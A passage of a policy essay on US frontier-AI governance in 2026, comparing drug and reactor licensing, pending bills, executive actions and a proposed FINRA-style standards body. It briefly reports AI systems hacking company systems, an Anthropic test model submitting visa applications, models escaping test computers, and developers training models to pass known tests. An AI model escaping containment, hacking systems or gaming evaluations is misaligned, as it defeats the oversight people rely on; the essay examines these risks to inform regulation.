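The United States came close to this sequence in the summer of 2026 without a licensing statute. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, much as a drug goes through a phase 2 trial before a phase 3 trial. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited start "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes this as formalising government approval for the release of frontier models. No statute specified what OpenAI had to prove, and nothing obliged officials to give reasons or decide by a certain date. A licensing law could set that standard and impose those duties.

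A license required only for public release would come too late for some dangers. A drug in a warehouse harms nobody, while a reactor is dangerous once it contains fuel, even if it sells no electricity. Frontier models are more like reactors, because developers use them internally before releasing them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The incident affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, responded by seeking rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

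For AI, the closest match to the NRC's fuel-loading decision would be a check before a developer first uses a new model internally. The counterpart to the NRC's resident inspectors would be government evaluators who work inside a company, where they could see how its staff use a model that the public doesn't yet know about.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell are sympathetic to approval regulation but think simply copying drug regulation would suit frontier AI badly. One difficulty is defining the product. A pill's molecule stays the same for decades, whereas developers retrain models and change their instructions after release. A customer can also connect a harmless chat model to software that lets it run programs. One company may train the model, a second adapt it and a third sell it to the public, and it isn't obvious which should apply for approval.

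Nuclear and drug regulators have partial answers to the problem of products that change after approval. The FDA sorts changes in drug manufacturing by risk, requiring prior approval for major ones and an annual report for minor ones. A reactor operator can modify a plant without permission unless the change meets listed criteria, such as causing more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents. Since 2022 the FDA has had explicit legal authority to approve a plan of future changes to a medical device, which lets makers of AI-based devices carry out those updates without a new application each time. A developer of frontier models could agree on a similar plan with a regulator, though only for changes it could foresee.

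It is also hard to decide what a trial would measure. A drug trial tests one use and counts outcomes such as deaths or heart attacks, but a frontier model has no single use, and many of the feared harms have never happened. Carpenter and Ezell point to deep uncertainty, in which nobody can list all the possible harms or say how likely they are.

The number of requests an AI model handles makes the problem worse. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000, which is reassuring for many drugs. By the same calculation, a model that passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests could still fail on almost one request in 1,000, or nearly 100,000 times a day if it handles 100 million requests daily. This assumes that users make random requests, but a criminal will look for the ones that make the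 model fail.

Testing an AI model can itself cause harm. A bad reaction in a drug trial usually harms only the participants, who have agreed to the risk, but a model that escapes from a test computer can harm people who never agreed to it. Regulators may therefore need to approve the test conditions, such as cutting the computer off from the internet, as well as the results.

The two agencies also apply different standards. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, so it will accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would reject in a headache pill. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and a federal appeals court held in 1987 that it may not consider cost when it sets that level. An AI licence could follow either approach. A benefit test would require officials to estimate what a general-purpose model is worth to millions of users. A fixed safety level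 would avoid that calculation but would hold a model that might cure diseases to the same standard as one that writes advertisements.

Because of these problems, an AI licence would give weaker assurance than a drug approval. The incentive in the worked example would remain, since even a rough test that companies must pass gives them a reason to look for the dangers it covers. But officials would learn less from a pass about dangers the test doesn't cover, and they would be wrong to treat it as general proof of safety.

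### "An FDA for AI" since 2017

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that criminal law and lawsuits could not adequately deal with harms from complex algorithms. He proposed a federal agency, like the Food and Drug Administration, that would review the most dangerous algorithms before sale and have the expertise, political independence and power to approve them.

The idea reached Congress in 2023. In May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke licences. Microsoft also proposed licensing that month. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that included a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

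Support for licensing then declined. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, contrasts OpenAI's open advocacy of licensing with later federal concern about overregulation. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval for releases would be "disastrous". Legislators continued to draft narrower schemes. A 2024 Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* proposed a testing programme to give Congress evidence for later rules.

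The power to block models had returned to the centre of the debate by September 2026. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### The designs before Congress

Three bills were the leading proposals in Congress in early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, first introduced in July. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of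 the three with sponsors from both parties.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Its sponsors introduced the frontier section as a separate bill on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block | What triggers a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private auditors | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval |
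| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, judged after tests against federal standards |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors | Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk, in the July text |
| Sunstein's commission | Left open | The commission, in emergencies; licensing left open | An imminent or catastrophic threat |

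The first three rows draw on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, who consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. They think MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's existing practice, and that FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Of the three bills, MONITOR is closest to the FDA's present system, because a company would need permission before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act is more like the 1938 drug law with compulsory testing added. A model would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary could block its release if it still seemed too dangerous. The act would require tests before internal use as well as public release, so of the three it addresses the danger of unreleased models most directly.

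The SAFE AI draft also borrows from reactor licences, which govern how a plant runs as well as whether it may run. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates models, could make companies specify and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources they put into development. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues take to mean that it could ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The sponsors want the act to set minimum standards that states may exceed, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

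The FRONTIER Act's blocking power resembles the Health Secretary's power to suspend a drug as an imminent hazard. The July version, which Lori Trahan's office summarised, defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including help with a weapon and a model's escape from its developer's control. Every developer that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

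The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas in a licensing system the burden of proof falls on the developer. Daily fines for disobeying could reach $10 million per violation, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's other rules. The section would also have been the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which might have ruled out an export-law order like the one the Commerce Department had used against Anthropic a month earlier.

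FRONTIER's standard for auditors is closer to the one for FDA approval, because they would assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remains. The July text would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risks, but the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

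In his September outline for an AI Regulatory Commission, Sunstein says the commission should be able to investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules, impose fines, issue emergency orders and exchange information with similar bodies abroad. Courts should review its fines and rules, and probably its emergency orders. The commission might need to weigh costs and benefits in its rules and consult the Secretaries of State and Defense in certain cases. Sunstein marks as "not clear" whether it should have a licensing power or receive funding from AI companies. His commission would therefore have a lot of authority over companies, but it might not have to approve every model before release.

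Start dates matter because models change quickly. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, its main standards would not have applied until mid-2028. FRONTIER's July version gave officials 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors, and no auditor could start work before then. The only deadline in Sunstein's outline is for a report on risks, due within 90 days of the commission's creation.

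A government that tests models itself would not have to wait for an auditing industry to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. It adds that any gate run by CAISI would be effective only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to run it.

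None of the three bills would create an insulated agency, because all of them would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. The July FRONTIER text gave most of the work, including the licensing of auditors, to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. As a critic observed in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the text created that office in a single line of its definitions, which let the Commerce Secretary appoint the official without the Senate's consent. The bills would copy some of the older agencies' powers without the political independence that Tutt wanted to go with those powers.

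### Objections to licensing

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, has been among the most persistent opponents. In 2023 its analyst Adam Thierer argued against licensing and a new federal AI bureaucracy, saying that existing agencies and the courts could address many harms as they appeared. The FDA already reviews AI in medical devices, and the highway safety agency deals with driverless cars.

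This objection works well for harms that belong to one industry. It is weaker for a model's ability to break into computer networks, which exists before anyone uses the model for a particular purpose and can affect every industry at once. The new bureaucracy might also be smaller than it sounds, because CAISI already exists. A June draft of the frontier legislation would have written it into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

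A more serious complaint is that compliance costs favour large companies. In the worked example, an $8 million test is a small expense for a developer that expects to earn $100 million. A start-up, however, might have a model worth $8 million, with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. Releasing it would cost the public $1 million on average, well below the model's value, but the test would use up everything the start-up could earn. The start-up would then give up, leaving its larger rivals with one fewer competitor.

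Supporters reply that the rules should cover only the biggest developers. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the July FRONTIER bill in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte for focusing on the "handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. A developer that spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years would have had few duties beyond publishing safety information and reporting serious incidents. This largely answers the complaint on behalf of start-ups, but it leaves out any dangerous model that a small company builds cheaply. Officials could have raised the thresholds by rule but would have needed a new law to lower them.

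Some critics suspected in 2023 that OpenAI wanted licensing to keep competitors out. Altman's later opposition to licensing makes that less convincing, though OpenAI may have changed its view of which rules would help it.

Companies also worry about their trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules could put them at risk. AI safety groups answered that having no outside auditors would be riskier. Drug companies already give the FDA their formulas and manufacturing methods, and federal law forbids FDA staff to reveal trade secrets. But a stolen model can be copied and used immediately, so evaluators with access to models would need much stronger computer security than most agencies have.

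Delay also harms people, who lose the benefits of a good model while officials study it, and a regulator gets more blame for a visible disaster than for a useful product that arrived late. Deadlines can reduce this harm. Under the 1938 rule, a drug could be sold after sixty days if the FDA had not acted, whereas a drug is not approved automatically when the FDA misses one of its review targets. Automatic approval of frontier licences would protect developers from a slow agency, but it would also allow the release of models that nobody had finished checking. If a missed deadline meant refusal, an official could block a model by doing nothing.

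The last objection applies especially to the three bills. A licence for a frontier model could be worth billions of dollars, and a Commerce Secretary who answers to the President would decide who got one. The President could delay approval for a company that had criticised him, or speed it up for a donor. Written standards, published reasons and court appeals would limit this, and FRONTIER's July text included versions of all three for emergency orders. They help less when the decision depends on how much danger is acceptable, because courts usually defer to officials on technical questions and a biased official can give a plausible technical reason. Moving the power to a commission with fixed terms would protect applicants better, but voters would have no official they could remove for a bad decision.

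## The case for leaving the decisions with elected officials

People who want elected officials to control frontier AI argue that voters can remove an official who makes a bad decision. They disagree about which officials should decide. Some think the public's representatives should decide together how much danger is acceptable, which in practice means a legislature. Others would let a president decide, because one person can act quickly and take the blame.

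### Dahl's argument against rule by experts

Robert Dahl, a Yale political scientist, asked whether some public decisions had become too complicated for democracy. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) examined the old idea of guardianship, which is rule by a small group with superior knowledge and virtue. He tested it on nuclear weapons because he thought hardly any subject gave it better support. As early as 1953, he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted on the website Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

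Dahl separated knowledge of means from judgement about ends. A physicist can estimate how many people a warhead would kill, but training in physics doesn't help anyone decide the moral question of whether to destroy an enemy city in retaliation for the destruction of their own. Dahl saw no reason to think that nuclear planners had unusual moral ability, and he suspected that their specialism might dull it. He also didn't expect anyone to train people who had both kinds of knowledge. He suggested asking any philosopher or scientist who claimed to have both for policies in a dozen fields, then letting specialists in each field mark the answers.

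Experts also make mistakes about means. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. The Pentagon later suggested that both sides go back to missiles with one warhead.

Dahl's most original argument is that when a policy choice involves risk, there is no single right answer for an expert to know, because the choice depends on how a person feels about risk. His main example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In it, a flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. Another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, and most people choose the first. When researchers describe the same programmes by how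 many people would die, most people choose the second. Sophisticated respondents change their minds as often as naive ones.

Decisions about releasing AI models have the same structure. Suppose government testers estimate that a model would raise the chance of a major attack on the power grid next year from 1% to 2%, and economists expect it to save businesses $50 billion. If an attack would cost $1 trillion, the model adds an average loss of $10 billion, so releasing it seems worthwhile. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome could still oppose the release. The testers' training doesn't equip them to judge who is right.

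Dahl warned that moral and factual judgements are hard to separate when nobody knows the probabilities. A legislature could try to settle the question of values itself and leave the measurements to experts, for example by banning any model that raises the yearly risk of such an attack above 1.5%. But the testers would have to estimate that risk from a few dozen simulated break-ins, and a cautious tester might say 2% where a bold one would say 1%. The testers would then be making the value judgement that legislators thought they had made by setting the limit.

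Dahl's argument does not apply to every independent agency. The guardians he describes hold power permanently, and the people can get it back only by revolution, whereas Congress could abolish an AI commission by passing a law. Dahl treated the abuse of delegated power as a serious but separate problem. He also argued that people learn to govern themselves by making mistakes, which is persuasive for most policies but much less so when nobody could undo the mistake.

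### Downey on delegation that nobody revisits

Congress may have the power to abolish an agency yet never seriously question it. Leah Downey, a political economist at King's College London, thinks this has happened with central banks. According to Pino's critical review, *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?* (2025), her book *Our Money* (2024) defines a healthy democracy as one whose legislature keeps an effective power to change policy over time.

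Downey gave an example in The Rhodes Center Podcast's *Independent from who exactly?* (2025). A British member of Parliament asked Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, whether the Bank could change the way it pays interest to commercial banks. Downey found his written reply dismissive. Members who still wanted the change would have to pass a law against the advice of the country's leading expert, which takes much more confidence than asking a question. Downey argues that legislators eventually stop using powers they still have, voters notice that elections change little, and some of them turn to a politician who promises to break the rules. If she is right, insulating agencies from politics helps to produce the kind of leader it is supposed to guard against.

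Downey wants the legislature to return to these decisions regularly instead of handing them over once. Hughes, in *Banking on Democracy*, replies that Congress already does much of this. Since 1980 it has changed which banks the Fed regulates, how the Fed supervises them and what kinds of lending the Fed may do. Hughes doubts that legislators could go further and manage agencies continuously, and asks whether Congress would choose which antitrust cases the FTC brings. His history shows that delegation has not disabled Congress altogether. Downey's wider claim is hard to test, because other things, such as party conflict, also weaken Congress.

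Her argument is stronger for AI than for money, because laws about AI go out of date faster. A delegation written in early 2023 would have been designed around chatbots, but by 2026 AI agents were hacking into companies. Congress could force itself to review an agency's powers by giving them an expiry date, as it has done with some surveillance powers.

Downey accepts that her approach rules out binding commitments, which Kydland and Prescott thought governments needed. A developer planning two years of work would not know what the next Congress would require, but there would be a public debate before the rules changed.

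### One leader to blame

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for a single executive in 1788, saying that one person can decide quickly and in secret, and that the public can't tell whom to blame when several people share a decision. In August 2025 Vice President JD Vance defended political influence over the Federal Reserve by saying that the people decide through their elected representatives, including the President. The American Mind's *The Case Against Federal Reserve Independence* argues that officials with so much power must ultimately answer to elected leaders. Some lawyers also argue that the Constitution requires presidential control, which is a separate question from whether such control works well.

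Speed and secret information matter more for AI than for interest rates. If a model started breaking into hospital computer systems, a president could speak to the developer, the Commerce Secretary and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) within hours. The President also gets intelligence about foreign governments' attempts to steal models. Congress could require spy agencies to brief a commission, but the commission could not direct what they look for.

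The threat of losing office works less well. Donald Trump cannot run for President again, so voters cannot punish him directly for a bad decision about AI. That may free him to do what he thinks is right, as Maskin and Tirole would expect, but it leaves voters no way to correct him if he doesn't share their goals. They can punish his party, and Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, as Hashim and colleagues note. But people also vote on prices, wars and many other matters, so nobody can say how much of that result was about AI.

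### Executive control in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking ability. Officials discussed vetting models before release, and some publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

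On 2 June Trump signed a narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The NSA would use a secret benchmark to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which officials would help select. The order ruled out using the scheme to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

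Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed letter" to Anthropic. Such a letter tells a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

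The Commerce Department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The likely legal basis was a 2018 export law that lets the department act against activities that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about a method of bypassing the models' safeguards.

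The department then allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. On 30 June, eighteen days after the letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). Anthropic said it would restore Fable 5 worldwide the next day, and DW reported that the company would work with the government on a protocol for AI. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 on 8 July. In early August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, and kept the text secret.

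On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Also on 14 September, John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, said that "Congress has a job to do" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026).

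Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed a two-page accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia and with Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of checks on their frontier models: internal controls, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. They also agreed to make sure their models don't hack into systems, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents. The accord created no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

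Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. They commissioned a report on risks and did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

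On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold its first board review. Companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that misses a date faces no penalty (Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

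### Arbitrary power or quick action

Critics see this record as licensing without a law. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It warns that secret rules could let a president give the Republican Party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's product while approving a rival's. It does not claim that either has happened.

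The choice of Anthropic is harder to explain away. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, so some observers suspected retaliation. The quick withdrawal of the controls counts a little against that suspicion, but the evidence that would settle it is secret, as is the evidence anyone outside government would need to judge whether the letter stopped a real danger. Khanna argues that people may not believe a department that has quarrelled with a developer, and this applies here even if Lutnick was right.

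Defenders of this arrangement can point to its speed. The government restricted two models, reviewed them and released them again in less than three weeks, while the FDA took more than two years to withdraw Makena after proposing to do so. Senator Hawley said it was good that the administration was doing some testing informally, though he wanted "a little more process around it". Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

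The claim of clear responsibility is weaker. Lutnick signed the letter, the NSA's director decides which models the June scheme covers, and the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force. Trump claimed the power to control AI while dismissing the danger as a hoax and telling companies to police themselves. A voter who thought the June letter was a mistake could blame the President, but only because Anthropic had made the letter public. Someone who thought an unsafe model had been approved would not know who approved it or by what test.

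Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is more pessimistic. Drawing on Trump's September post, he argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that any new federal AI regulator would also answer to the White House, so putting the power in a statute would not remove the President's influence over it.

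### Presidents and legislatures

The democratic argument gives a president no special claim to these decisions. In Dahl's own example, nuclear weapons, an elected leader already has the final say. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* calls the result a "nuclear monarchy", in which a president can order a launch alone while a few experts make daily policy and parliaments stand aside. Even when an elected leader is given a decision, the leader may not understand it or make it. Dahl retold an officer's account of the locked case that holds the President's launch messages. According to the officer, aides knew the combination from Johnson's presidency to Carter's, but no president did, and none received updates when the contents changed.

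A legislature represents people who voted against the president as well as those who voted for him, and it has to debate and vote in public. Downey opposes Trump's attempt to control the Fed for this reason, although she also opposes the Fed's present independence. She says that if Vance's concern were democracy, the administration would ask Congress to change the Federal Reserve Act. The same objection applies to the June letter. Trump could have asked Congress for the power to block models. Instead, his order disclaimed that power, and ten days later his Commerce Secretary used an export law. Lori Trahan makes a related argument that her FRONTIER bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department "out in the open" instead of inside the national security agencies. That would make the decisions easier to see but leave them with the executive.

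By early December, eight months after the Mythos announcement, Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that he had never used a chatbot and that Congress was "not the expert on this subject". Legislators cannot sensibly vote on every model release, and they would be too slow in an emergency. But they can decide which dangers are unacceptable, who may act against them and for how long.

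The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to override the decision. An override would be hard to use because, since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the President can veto. Congress could avoid that problem by making every emergency order expire after, say, sixty days unless both houses voted to extend it. FRONTIER's July text instead left renewals to the Secretary.

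Closer supervision would need legislators who understood the subject. Between 1946 and 1977, American law required the government's nuclear agencies to keep a joint committee of eighteen members of Congress "fully and currently informed". Its members served for years, had their own expert staff and strongly influenced nuclear policy. Critics complained that they had come to promote the industry they were supposed to oversee.

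## The case for a private standards body under government supervision

Congress can also give most of the work to a private organisation that the industry pays for and a government agency supervises. Supporters expect the companies to supply knowledge and money while a public official makes the final decisions. *Trump v. Slaughter* has given them another argument, because a President can now dismiss most commissioners but not the board of a private organisation.

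### How FINRA works

The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. It is a supervised self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Brokerage firms that deal with the public must join FINRA, so its rules cover almost the whole trade, and a firm it expels usually has to close. Members fund FINRA through fees. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, so the industry governors need at least two public governors to vote with them to win a majority (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or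 recent link with one.

FINRA drafts a new rule and sends it to the SEC. Once the SEC approves the rule, it has the force of law for every member. The SEC can also delete FINRA's rules or add its own. Enforcement also starts inside FINRA. If its examiners find that a broker sold a pensioner bonds that were far too risky for her, a FINRA panel can fine him or bar him from the business. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

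Congress has approved similar bodies for futures trading, the power grid and horse racing. For example, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes reliability standards for the grid under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

### How the idea reached the White House

Mark Thomas, who had worked in the White House budget office, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026 in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. A developer that delays a model for a month to fix a fault may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A rule requiring every developer to fix the fault would remove that disadvantage.

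Google adopted the idea in June. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) describes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, with a board of independent directors and industry representatives. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. Because common standards don't exist yet, each developer would start by publishing its own safety framework, and an audit firm would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Audits of the models themselves would come later. Developers could correct faults before an auditor finished its report, and the reports would go to the FARO in confidence. At first, then, a developer could pass by following a weak framework, and the public would not see the report. Google's announcement (Walker, 2026) called the audits "voluntary".

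Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calling for a Standards Body that would develop the tests and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. A model would count as frontier based on its scores on a set of benchmarks. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to go on sale in the United States. The body would eventually keep some tests secret so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the dangers grew serious enough.

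Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella praised the plan. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with power to block a model from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a plan for a body that would report to the SEC. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal, reported that the plan had reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. It was meant to satisfy both banks worried about AI-assisted hacking and AI companies annoyed by the government's improvised restrictions. The body's tests, its funding and the SEC's exact role were not public. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but by late August progress had reportedly stalled (Hess 2026,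 *US still pinning down AI approach*). In September, Gadinis described Treasury's version as reporting to a Treasury official. The voluntary accord that Trump and the companies signed later that month created no such body, and the Vice President presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

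### Thomas's design

Thomas published the most detailed version of this proposal on 30 July. Membership would be compulsory for any developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations. The supervising agency would control that threshold, because members could otherwise change it to burden competitors. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them.

He would build the supervisor from the part of CAISI that tests models and keep it in the Commerce Department. The SEC knows how to oversee self-regulators, but its staff lack the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

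Member companies would elect the industry governors, because giving each company a seat would make the board too large. Elections also make it harder for one company to push through a rule that mainly hurts its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto the choice. This process should select people both sides respect, but it also lets half of the industry governors block a well-qualified critic.

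Thomas worries that members of the standards body would write one set of rules and then stop. Suppose a model escapes from a test computer and the supervisor wants a rule on isolating such computers. The supervisor could ask the body for the rule within, say, ninety days, and impose its own if the response was late or inadequate. The power grid's supervisor can demand a standard on a given subject but cannot impose consequences for a poor response, while the SEC can rewrite rules directly. Thomas's proposal combines these powers, and adds public comment, written reasons and court review to stop the supervisor from taking over the drafting.

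Models would have to pass safety tests before developers released them publicly or used them internally. The standards body would audit companies throughout a model's life and try to settle most disputes by getting the company to fix the fault. A company could appeal a formal decision to the body's board, then to the government supervisor and then to a federal court. The standards body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave large fines and the suspension of released models to the supervisor. The supervisor could also bring its own cases, which would give the standards body a reason not to ignore violations.

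Providers of computing power would fund the standards body through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. A levy of 0.1% on $200 billion of annual computing sales, for example, would raise $200 million a year. The statute would set upper and lower limits on the rate. The levy would reduce any one developer's financial influence over the body, though some large computing providers, including Google, also develop frontier models.

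Each company would also name safety officers to sit on a joint committee that reports directly to the board. Officers might need a licence from the organisation to sign off tests. An officer would then risk losing her licence if she approved bad work, and could take it to another employer if she refused.

The full design needs a statute. In the meantime, Thomas suggests, the President could sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets companies cooperate on national defence without breaking antitrust law. Federal departments could then buy only from developers that followed the voluntary body's standards.

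### What a private board would protect

Thomas argues mainly that the President can now control any supervising agency, so independence has to come from the private board. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This is firmer protection than Sunstein's suggestion that a President might promise not to dismiss commissioners, because a President could withdraw that promise but not the board's protections.

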